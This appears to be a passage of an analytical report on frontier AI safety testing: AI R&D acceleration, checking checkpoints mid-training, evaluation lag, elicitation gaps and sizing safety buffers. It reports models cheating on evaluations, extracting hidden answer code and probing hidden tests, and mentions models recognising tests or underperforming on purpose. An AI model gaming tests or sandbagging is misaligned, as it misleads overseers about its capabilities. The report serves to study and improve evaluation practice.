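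Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are close to what an outsider would need to convert months into effective compute.

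Anthropic's public risk report in August had suggested a slower pace. It acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below twofold, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

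The difference between "below two" and "about two" matters because a threshold lies there. Anthropic's current policy counts "dramatic acceleration" as a capability threshold. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

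This was METR's second such objection of the year. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In the autumn, METR found such a speedup.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models. This was almost four months after the date of the models in the August report.

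### Converting months into compute multiples

If effective compute grows by a factor of G in a year at a steady rate, two formulas convert between the calendar and compute:

growth in m months = G^(m/12)

months needed for a K-fold step = 12 × log K / log G

G is 9 in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, in which compute and algorithms each contribute 3×. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' growth into one, so G becomes 9², or 81. The table applies the same rule to METR's central estimate of the acceleration and to 1.3 and 3, values METR would not have found surprising.

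| Pace | Growth in a year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time for a 4× step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9× | 1.7× | 3× | 7.6 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 17× | 2.0× | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Twice as fast | 81× | 3× | 9× | 3.8 months |
| Three times as fast | 729× | 5.2× | 27× | 2.5 months |

A six-month rule therefore becomes looser as progress speeds up. At the ordinary pace, it allows a 3× increase between checks, which makes it stricter than a 4× rule. At twice that pace, it allows a 9× increase, slightly more than one and a half 4× steps. The developer would then have to check every three months to keep growth between checks at 3×.

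On the curve for a typical multi-step task, with an exponent of 0.5, a model that succeeds 12% of the time would reach 29% after six months at the ordinary pace and 49% at twice that pace. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would reach 7% and 22%, respectively. A single new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that task could add the equivalent of more than four months of growth at the doubled pace, unless the yearly figure already includes such techniques.

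The second formula gives 8.8 months for a fivefold step at the ordinary pace and 4.4 months at twice that pace. So a technique that arrives just after a check could by itself add more than six months of ordinary growth.

If training compute keeps growing at 3× a year, as METR's findings suggest it might, algorithms must provide a 27-fold gain each year for effective compute to grow 81×. A developer who checks at every fourfold increase in raw compute would wait 15 months between checks. In that time, effective compute would grow about 16-fold at the ordinary pace and more than 240-fold at the 81× pace.

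The starting figure of 9× is only an illustration, and a different figure would change every row of the table. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew 35× a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, effective compute grows 5.9× in six months, and a 4× step takes 4.7 months, without any acceleration. Doubling the pace would cut the time for a 4× step to 2.3 months, which is shorter than any calendar interval the companies have adopted.

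METR measured the pace of benchmark scores, so applying its estimate to effective compute assumes that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. This assumption is reasonable for a broad index over a limited range, but less so for a single dangerous skill. A developer can instead use its internal data to calculate how much effective compute it gained over the past six months, and shorten the next interval between checks if the gain was too large.

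The models in the August report date from 15 July, but the public didn't learn that they might have crossed Anthropic's threshold until METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days later. At 81× a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 in that time, so the company could have advanced by nearly a whole 4× interval before the public knew.

### Jumps between successive models

Averages can hide large jumps in capability, some of which appear in published test results. METR's tasks measure how well a model can work on software without supervision, an ability that would also help it carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. Developers have submitted successive models to the same tasks.

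| Earlier model | Later model | Time between releases | Change in 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | GPT-5 | Just under 4 months | 1 h 32 min to 2 h 17 min (1.5×) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | About 2 months | 6 h 34 min to 6 h 30 min (no real change) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months | About 5 h to about 12 h (2.4×) |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). At the stricter standard of 80% success, the horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25. The step was slightly smaller than the 2025 trend predicts for four months.

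*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude models. The trends in the earlier table predict growth of about 1.5× to 1.6× in two and a half months, well short of 2.4×. In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by early March she thought this much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with five hours for Opus 4.5, that range allows for anything from almost no improvement to a 13-fold one.

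Nguyen and Fithian found that between roughly 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. All six models have time horizons above that range, where difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so the multiples in the table are roughly comparable.

Anthropic's version of the capabilities index shows another large step. The company fitted a line to the scores of its most capable models up to Opus 4.6, and that line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by about two months and scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. A six-month interval between safety checks, if based on the average rate, would have allowed for a total gain of about seven points.

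Releases are an imperfect stand-in for checks during training. A company may have tested many checkpoints between two releases, so that each interval between tests contained only part of the published jump. Releases can also hide a jump, because companies do not always release models in order of capability. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower on Anthropic's index, only about one point above the old line. Someone comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 would see steady progress and miss the stronger model that Anthropic had already built and was using.

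Release dates can also make growth within a training run look slower than it is. Suppose a company releases two models six months apart, and the second has ten times the effective compute of the first. That averages to a 3.2× increase every three months. But if the company trained the second model from scratch at a steady rate over the last 100 days, that model matched the first one's effective compute on day 10 and grew tenfold in the next 90 days. All of that growth could fall between two checks three months apart.

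The test conditions may differ too. By the time evaluators test the second model, they often have better scaffolding or allow more thinking time, so some of the measured gain comes from the new set-up. To separate that part from the improvement in the model itself, they would have to rerun the older model under the new conditions.

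## Testing a model that is still in training

Published test results mostly describe finished models. During training, testers have to work with a checkpoint that may barely follow instructions, and the model will have improved by the time they report. They first bring the checkpoint closer to the form an attacker or employee would use, then run quick tests, and bring in human experts if those tests show warning signs.

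### Choosing and preparing a checkpoint

The natural checkpoint to test is the one saved when the check is due. If the developer plans to change the training data or start a long stretch of reinforcement learning, it should also save a checkpoint just before the change and another soon after, because capabilities may start to grow faster at that point.

Testing several checkpoints is better than testing one because it shows the trend. A success rate of 30% is more worrying if the rate on the same test was 10% a week earlier. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described evaluating several "snapshots" (checkpoints). It based its final judgement on the versions it might release and on the trend during training.

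A developer can also compare the new model with one it has already tested in depth. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would do this when a model needed stronger security than the company could yet supply. It would track the capabilities of any newer model during pretraining and count that model as comparable once its effective compute equalled the older model's. This is quick because neither model needs fine-tuning, but it would miss a skill that the older model lacked.

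Any further test needs a checkpoint that can follow instructions. A base model continues text, so if a tester asks it to break into a server, it may just write more requests like that one. Testers therefore copy the checkpoint and fine-tune the copy while the main run carries on. Version 2.2 required, at minimum, basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

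A model that refuses to write an attack scores zero, just like a model that can't write one, so developers keep "helpful-only" versions that answer even harmful requests. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolding available. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since outsiders could do the same.

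Preparing a checkpoint for testing can take a lot of computing. Anthropic's 2023 standard allowed for extra post-training equal to 1% of the training compute. In a 100-day run, that would occupy all the chips for one day, or a tenth of them for ten days. Doing this for five checkpoints would take 5% of the training compute for preparation alone.

Anthropic expected that at higher safety levels it might have to fully fine-tune unfinished models before testing them. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, so this step would have added about nine days to the evaluation lag of every check.

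### Automated tests

OpenAI sets alert levels for its automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on fixing problems in laboratory work. They also check whether a model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. Developers can run automated tests like these on many checkpoints, but the tests measure the danger only indirectly.

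Automated tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely more on trends across models, which are noisy, and on the impressions of employees who had used the model.

A newer problem is that models can cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

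If a model cheats on a task, counting the task as a success overstates the model's skill, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. If the check is for hacking skills, the cheating is evidence of them. Someone has to read the records and decide how to score each case, so an automated test takes longer than it appears to.

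Testers are more likely to miss their own mistakes when they have a few days to test one checkpoint among many. Even with Mythos Preview, a model it was preparing to give to partners, Anthropic found oversights late in the evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

### Expert tests and studies with people

If the automated results suggest danger, OpenAI can follow up with "Deep Dives", which include laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can ask for Deep Dives before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

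The most direct study of misuse is an uplift trial. In the version Anthropic outlined in 2023, researchers recruit people about as skilled as the likely attackers, give only some of them the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. Recruiting and supervising two groups takes far longer than running an automated test, and by the end the tested checkpoint may be well behind the model in training.

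Expert panels are quicker than trials with novices, but they produce informed opinions rather than measurements of what novices achieve. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), specialists devised their own biological scenarios and tried them on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They then scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

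In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a recent exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Sixteen people worked on a task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another sixteen worked on one involving rare earths. Thirteen people in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

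These are estimates of what people would have done without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without it, but they are still useful for comparing one model with the next. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. A developer should settle that before the study starts, because afterwards almost any modest improvement can seem acceptable.

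### Why an unfinished model can score too low

Part of the reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually keep it fairly high for much of pretraining so that the model learns quickly, then lower it towards the end. Large steps keep pushing the weights past their best values, so the weights settle only when the steps get smaller. A checkpoint saved while the rate is high therefore tends to perform worse than the same model would after a short period of training at a falling rate.

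This can delay the check if the developer schedules checks by effective compute. Developers normally fit the baseline curve to finished models, whose learning rates have already come down. In the earlier worked example, a loss of 2.200 was 0.500 above the floor. Suppose a checkpoint measures 2.200 but would reach 2.183 with a lower learning rate. With an exponent of 0.05, that drop of less than 1% represents a doubling of effective compute. If every effective-compute estimate during the run is too low by that factor, a model that appears to have grown 4× has really grown 8×, and the check comes one doubling late.

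To correct for this, the developer can copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly at a lower learning rate, and measure the loss again. The main run can continue at the higher rate. The difference between the two losses is the correction for that model at that stage, and repeating the measurement later in the run shows whether the correction is changing.

The unfinished model also hasn't had its later fine-tuning. Testers can make up for some of this with a short fine-tune, but they have to train for the right skill. Snell and colleagues used this method to predict some skills that would otherwise appear only with about four times as much training compute.

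Gains may also be uneven, with much of the improvement coming late in the run. Fine-tuning may bring out a partly formed skill, but it can't show what the remaining pretraining will add.

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that testers could make the tasks easier to allow for the limits of an unfinished model. Testers can use a previous model's results to estimate how much easier. Suppose the previous model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, after brief fine-tuning, and 45% once finished. If its successor solves 30% at the same stage, the developer should expect well over 45% by the end and could set the mid-training alert level at 20% or less. This assumes that the new model gains at least as much in its later training as the old one did. It could easily gain more, because developers are quickly expanding reinforcement learning.

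### Measuring the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap can also make a checkpoint's score too low. Nobody knows the best score a given set of weights could achieve, so researchers estimate the gap by comparing the scores from an ordinary elicitation effort and a stronger one on the same model. The difference is a minimum estimate of the gap, because an even stronger effort might raise the score further.

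Allowing more attempts is one of the easiest ways to apply more effort. In the BoxNet puzzle results from Cheng and colleagues (2026), the gap between scores with one attempt and with 1,024 attempts grew from about 30 percentage points to 41 after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

A developer therefore can't measure the gap once and add it to every later result. Adding the original 30 points to the new single-attempt score of 9.9% would have given a prediction of 40% for 1,024 attempts, which is 11 points too low. Assuming that 1,024 attempts still multiply the score by about nine, as they did before the training, would have given 89%, which is far too high. The developer needs to repeat the stronger test on the new checkpoint.

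Fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself is a harder test. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI used adversarial fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them in fields such as biology and hacking. Because few outside organisations could repeat experiments of that size, OpenAI had experts review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final fine-tuning process.

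Developers may skip this step for newer models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report, reports that OpenAI ran such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice.

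Even an expensive study can leave part of the gap unmeasured. Some teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise had significant practical problems, which Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools rather than the model. A group with better software might have achieved more with the same weights. Models may also recognise tests or underperform on purpose, which can make a low score misleading.

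Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required testers to forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next full check, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. The company called these forecasts informal and the effects very hard to estimate. Recording them is still worthwhile, because testers can see at the next check how far off they were. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and reassesses its tests as techniques change.

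### How long checks take

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment. In that time, staff had to run tests, show that they had considered the most likely ways a model could cause harm, and write a report arguing that it was far enough from each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then had to reach a decision. A month is still a useful figure for planning a thorough check by a developer's own staff.

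Outside evaluators usually get less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published figures for tests before release. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so individual entries may be wrong. The last row of the table comes from METR (2026), whose preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks.

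| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
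| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release. METR had preliminary results after 22 days, but if the model had still been in training, it would have kept improving throughout that time.

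An evaluator with too little time may be unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining to give one is more honest than reporting a reassuring result from a hurried test, but the developer still lacks the answer it needs.

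The Decoder reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months but o3 for only days, and that people involved found the later testing less thorough and short of resources. METR had two to three weeks with o3, so not every tester seems to have been so rushed. OpenAI attributed part of the change to automation, and the head of its safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain shorter testing where a computer grades the answers, but it doesn't much speed up laboratory studies or experts' reading of transcripts.

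### The cost of a deeper check

Cost also limits how often a developer can test in depth. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that simulated network attacks cost $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt. At that price, 50 attempts cost $150,000 to $250,000, and 200 cost $600,000 to $1 million. For a score near 50%, going from 50 attempts to 200 only halves the standard error, to about 3.5 percentage points.

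Studies with people mainly use up experts' time. If all 32 participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise worked the full 16 hours, they spent 512 hours in total, not counting grading. Few people have the specialist knowledge for such work, so a developer that wants a deep check every few weeks may run out of suitable participants before it runs out of money.

### Frequent shallow checks and rare deep ones

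Frequent automated tests give prompt warning of changes they can detect. Suppose a test misses a dangerous checkpoint 20% of the time because of chance in the choice of questions. If the misses are independent, three tests in a row will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the first test misses the checkpoint because the model lacks a suitable tool, the second and third will miss it for the same reason.

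A deep check can find that kind of error and help the developer correct the shallow tests, but only if the developer runs both on the same checkpoint. Suppose a model scores 40% on an automated test and completes 60% of a realistic set of tasks when experts work with it. At the next deep check, the figures are 50% and 75%. On a straight line through these two points, an automated score of about 47% corresponds to 70% with expert help. A developer who wants to act when experts could reach 70% should therefore set the automated alert level at 47%.

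With only the first pair of scores, the developer might have assumed a constant difference of 20 points and set the alert at 50%. At that score, experts could already reach 75%. Two pairs of scores are very little data for fitting a line, and a new training method could change the relationship. The developer should repeat the comparison after any major change and set the alert somewhat lower in the meantime.

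Developers also need to run deep checks when the automated tests find nothing. Under OpenAI's framework, if no automated test crosses its alert level, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The company then learns little about dangers that the automated tests overlook. Running a few deep checks at fixed intervals, whatever the automated scores, would show how often the automated tests miss a danger.

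In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reserved the option to skip uplift trials and other demanding studies for models that do not advance the frontier. Skipping them is reasonable if a recent in-depth check covered a stronger model, since the new one is unlikely to change the result. It is riskier when the new model has had special training in a dangerous field, because the model could be weaker overall and still be better in that field.

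A developer can also run a fast check before employees start using a model and do slower work afterwards. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before making an early version widely available inside the company, on 24 February 2026. The review looked for signs that the model might damage internal systems, which is a narrower question than what the model could help an attacker do. Twenty-four hours is long enough to catch some obvious problems but too short for the expert studies that a threshold decision may need.

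### Which checkpoints companies have tested

A published score is useful for judging overshoot only if readers know which version of the model produced it. Companies have given outside testers versions from several stages:

- **GPT-4o:** Testers had various checkpoints at different stages of training from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch.
- **GPT-4.5:** METR tested an earlier checkpoint than the released model.
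- **Claude Sonnet 4.5:** The UK AI Security Institute received an early checkpoint seven days before launch.
- **GPT-5.5:** SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol:** METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

Testing an early checkpoint gives more warning but weaker evidence about the model that is released. A former OpenAI technical employee, cited by The Decoder, called it bad practice to rely on tests of checkpoints that the company then develops further, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Developers need to test both the checkpoint and the final model, because the early test can catch overshoot while there is time to act and the final test covers whatever the model learned afterwards.

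Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints of a model, but its cards focus on the final one. All the results in the Mythos 5.1 card's section on catastrophic risk come from the final checkpoint. The Mythos Preview card also mainly covers the final checkpoint, though it describes some behaviour of earlier ones and includes analyses of a helpful-only version. The descriptions of methods in both cards omit the number of checkpoints tested and how far through training each one came.

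Outsiders can therefore learn what the finished model could do, but not when it first became able to do it. To show this, a developer could publish the date of each tested checkpoint, its effective compute relative to the last fully checked model, and the date when the result came in. It would also need to describe the fine-tuning, tools and number of attempts allowed, because a better set-up at the later checkpoint could explain a rise in scores.

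## Calculating the size of the safety buffer

The safety buffer must cover a model's capability gains between two checks, its gains during the evaluation lag, and the elicitation gap. A developer can multiply estimates of all three to get the smallest buffer that is safe regardless of timing.

### The buffer formula

In the worst case, a model tests just under the alert level, so training continues until the next check, by which point effective compute has grown by a factor of K. The developer saves another checkpoint for that check and keeps training during the evaluation lag, which multiplies effective compute by a further factor, G. When the developer learns that the checkpoint passed the alert level, the model has K × G times the effective compute it had at that level.

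The elicitation gap, E, fits into the same unit. If better tools or fine-tuning would make the model perform like one with twice its effective compute, E is 2. To keep the model below the capability threshold, the developer needs a buffer, B, of at least:

B = K × G × E

Suppose a developer checks a model each time its effective compute grows 3×, the effective compute grows another 1.2× during each test, and a skilled attacker could get 2× more out of the model than the testers did. The buffer has to be 3 × 1.2 × 2 = 7.2×, so the alert level must correspond to a model with about a seventh of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

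In the earlier example with a danger threshold of 100, the buffer was a sum: 15 points for the interval plus 5 for the lag. Capability there rose by a fixed number of points a day, whereas effective compute grows by factors. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log B = log K + log G + log E

Logarithms are easiest to picture as numbers of doublings. An interval of 3× is 1.58 doublings, growth of 1.2× is 0.26, and a gap of 2× is 1. They add up to about 2.85 doublings, which gives the same 7.2× as multiplying the three factors. On a scale where every doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, a developer can add the points instead of multiplying.

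According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, developers set their buffers either in effective compute or in months. If growth is steady, the parts of a buffer measured in months can be added together. Suppose a developer checks every three months, waits one month for results, and faces a gap of 2× in effective compute. If effective compute grows 9× a year, that gap equals 3.8 months of progress, so the buffer has to be 3 + 1 + 3.8 = 7.8 months.

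The formula works only if capability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the same assumption and concludes that safety margins must widen as gains become less predictable, until protection becomes impractical. It argues that developers can handle sudden gains as long as these are rare, are limited to a narrow skill, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. No multiple of effective compute is certain to be a large enough buffer for a skill that can appear all at once.

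### What Anthropic's and Google's buffers left over

Anthropic's 2023 design had a 6× buffer and a 4× interval. Dividing the buffer by the interval leaves 1.5× to cover both growth during testing and the elicitation gap.

Anthropic meant to keep the elicitation gap small by testing with techniques close to its best. In its autonomy tests, it also counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. This built some allowance for elicitation into the test itself. But Anthropic checked for better fine-tuning and tools only every three months, so the 1.5× also had to cover any such improvements since the last check, and a single new technique worth 5× would have far exceeded it.

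Google's 2024 design had a 6× interval between checks and a 6× safety buffer, which left no margin for gains made during testing. A model just under the alert level at one check would reach the threshold at the next, before testing started.

Google's exact wording allowed slightly more room than this. Google planned tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. The 6× was therefore a minimum, and a model might have passed the tests earlier. But the buffer covered only one of these amounts, and a model could gain both nearly 6× in effective compute and nearly three months of fine-tuning between the same two checks.

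The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* called the 6× interval "at best pushing it". It argued that larger gaps between checks make a developer rely more on its theory that capabilities scale smoothly. A simpler objection, which follows from the formula, is that a buffer equal to the interval leaves no room for delay or error even if the theory is right.

### A 100-day training run

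In this illustrative example, a developer trains a model for 100 days with the same amount of compute every day, and effective compute is proportional to the compute spent so far. The developer's previous model, which tested just under the alert level, had a sixteenth of the new model's final effective compute. The new model matches that model's effective compute on day 6.25. The buffer is 6×, so the new model crosses the danger threshold on day 37.5. For now, the example assumes there is no elicitation gap.

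With a 4× interval, checks fall on days 25 and 100. Three quarters of the run lies between them.

The day-25 checkpoint is well above the alert level, so the check will trigger the alert if the tests are accurate. If training continues, the model reaches the threshold, at 1.5× the checkpoint's effective compute, by day 37.5. A 30-day evaluation ends on day 55, when the model has 2.2× the checkpoint's effective compute and has been over the threshold for two and a half weeks. To be safe, this developer would need either the result within 12.5 days or a buffer of 4 × 2.2 = 8.8×.

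A 2× interval puts checks on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. The buffer now leaves 3× for the lag, but a fixed delay uses up more of the buffer early in the run, when each day adds proportionally more to the compute already used. For a check on day t with a lag of L days, G = 1 + L/t. The table gives the buffer needed if the model was just under the alert level at the previous check.

| Day of check | Day the result arrives | Growth during the lag | Buffer needed with a 2× interval |
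|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 42.5 | 3.4× | 6.8× |
| 25 | 55 | 2.2× | 4.4× |
| 50 | 80 | 1.6× | 3.2× |

A 6× buffer is enough for the later checks but not for the one on day 12.5. In this run, the model would again cross the threshold on day 37.5, five days before the first result. The check on day 25 would also begin while testers were still working on the previous checkpoint, so the developer would need two teams. Halving the interval between checks helps much less than it should unless the tests also get faster.

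A developer that adds chips or improves its method partway through a real run would see more growth during the lag than the table shows.

### Allowing for uncertainty

The example left out the elicitation gap, which nobody can measure exactly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites researchers who raised results on CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, up to 20-fold by letting models use tools and reason step by step. A planner should therefore treat the gap as a range.

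Here is an illustrative calculation. The developer pauses training during tests, so G is 1, and checks every 4×. The elicitation gap follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its median is 2× and its 95th percentile is 5×. (Values below 1× count as no gap.) The standard deviation of the bell curve is:

σ = (ln 5 − ln 2) / 1.645 = 0.557

A model that was just under the alert level at one check has grown 4× by the next. If the buffer is 6×, the model is past the threshold whenever the gap is more than 6/4, or 1.5×. That is about half a standard deviation below the median:

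(ln 1.5 − ln 2) / 0.557 = −0.52

A gap larger than this occurs about 70% of the time, so the model is probably already past the threshold, even though training stopped for every test and the check took place on schedule. To keep the chance of passing the threshold to 5%, the buffer has to cover both the interval and the 95th percentile of the gap, which requires 4 × 5 = 20×.

Most models won't test just under the alert level. If a model is equally likely to pass that level at any point in the interval, measured in doublings, it has about a 28% chance of being past the threshold at the next check. A buffer of about 12× lowers that chance to 5%. These lower figures suit planning a scheme in advance, but once a model has tested just under the alert level, the 70% figure applies.

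The median of 2× and 95th percentile of 5× are assumptions that a developer should replace with its own measurements, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to them. If better testing lowered the median to 1.5× and the 95th percentile to 3×, a model in the worst case would still have a 50% chance of being past a 6× buffer, and the developer would need a 12× buffer to hold that chance to 5%.

### Showing that a test trips early enough

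All of these figures assume that the alert level really is as far below the threshold as the developer believes. To show that a test trips 6× short of danger, a developer has to do three things:

1. Describe the harm and work out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it.
2. Estimate how a model with those abilities would score on the tests.
3. Estimate how much less effective compute a model has when it reaches the alert score.

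*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the first steps. A company decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how harm could occur and sets its capability thresholds at the point where the risk would exceed that limit.

Google has done some of this work for hacking. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google then used hacking challenges to estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of such attacks. This method connects test scores to real harm, but it depends on expert judgement.

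Predicting what score a dangerous model would get is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that thresholds are often abstract. If the threshold is that a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a biological weapon, someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Testers can also give a model only partial tests, such as a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen, because they can't let an amateur build the weapon to see whether it works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also says that thresholds for hacking can be hard to set and evaluate, even though every member company has published a framework that covers hacking.

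*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling the threshold while designing the test, since disputes are far more damaging once the results are in. It also recommends testing at the critical level of difficulty as well as within a margin of it. Without the harder tasks, a developer can tell that a model has passed the alert level but has little idea how far it is from the critical level.

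Converting a score into a distance in effective compute causes the largest errors. In 2023, Anthropic set its alert level for autonomy at passing half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. It chose 50% as a conservative figure to "implement the 'safety buffer'", but it did not show that a model scoring 50% was 6× in effective compute away from being dangerous.

That depends on the pass rate at which danger actually begins and on how steeply the pass rate rises with effective compute. The table gives illustrative buffers for a 50% alert level, using the curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores and the same three exponents as before.

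| Pass rate at which danger begins | Buffer if the exponent is 0.25 | Buffer if it is 0.5 | Buffer if it is 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14× | 3.8× | 2.0× |
| 80% | 93× | 9.6× | 3.4× |
| 90% | About 1,900× | 43× | 7.6× |

The same alert level could therefore provide a buffer between 2× and almost 2,000×. A developer can narrow this range by measuring the exponent on its own models, but the pass rate at which danger begins has to come from studies of real harm.

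In its own review a year later, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one field were not explicitly designed to establish the 6× buffer. It said that existing techniques could not give confident predictions of a buffer, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The policy that followed dropped the number, and Anthropic instead asked whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. This standard better reflects the limits of the science but is harder for anyone outside Anthropic to check.

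Outsiders had already found the tests difficult to interpret. Anthropic called its test levels the "yellow line" and the "red line", and a reader responding to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* in 2024 could only guess that the yellow line might be 6× below the red line in effective compute.

### No developer appears to have published a calibration

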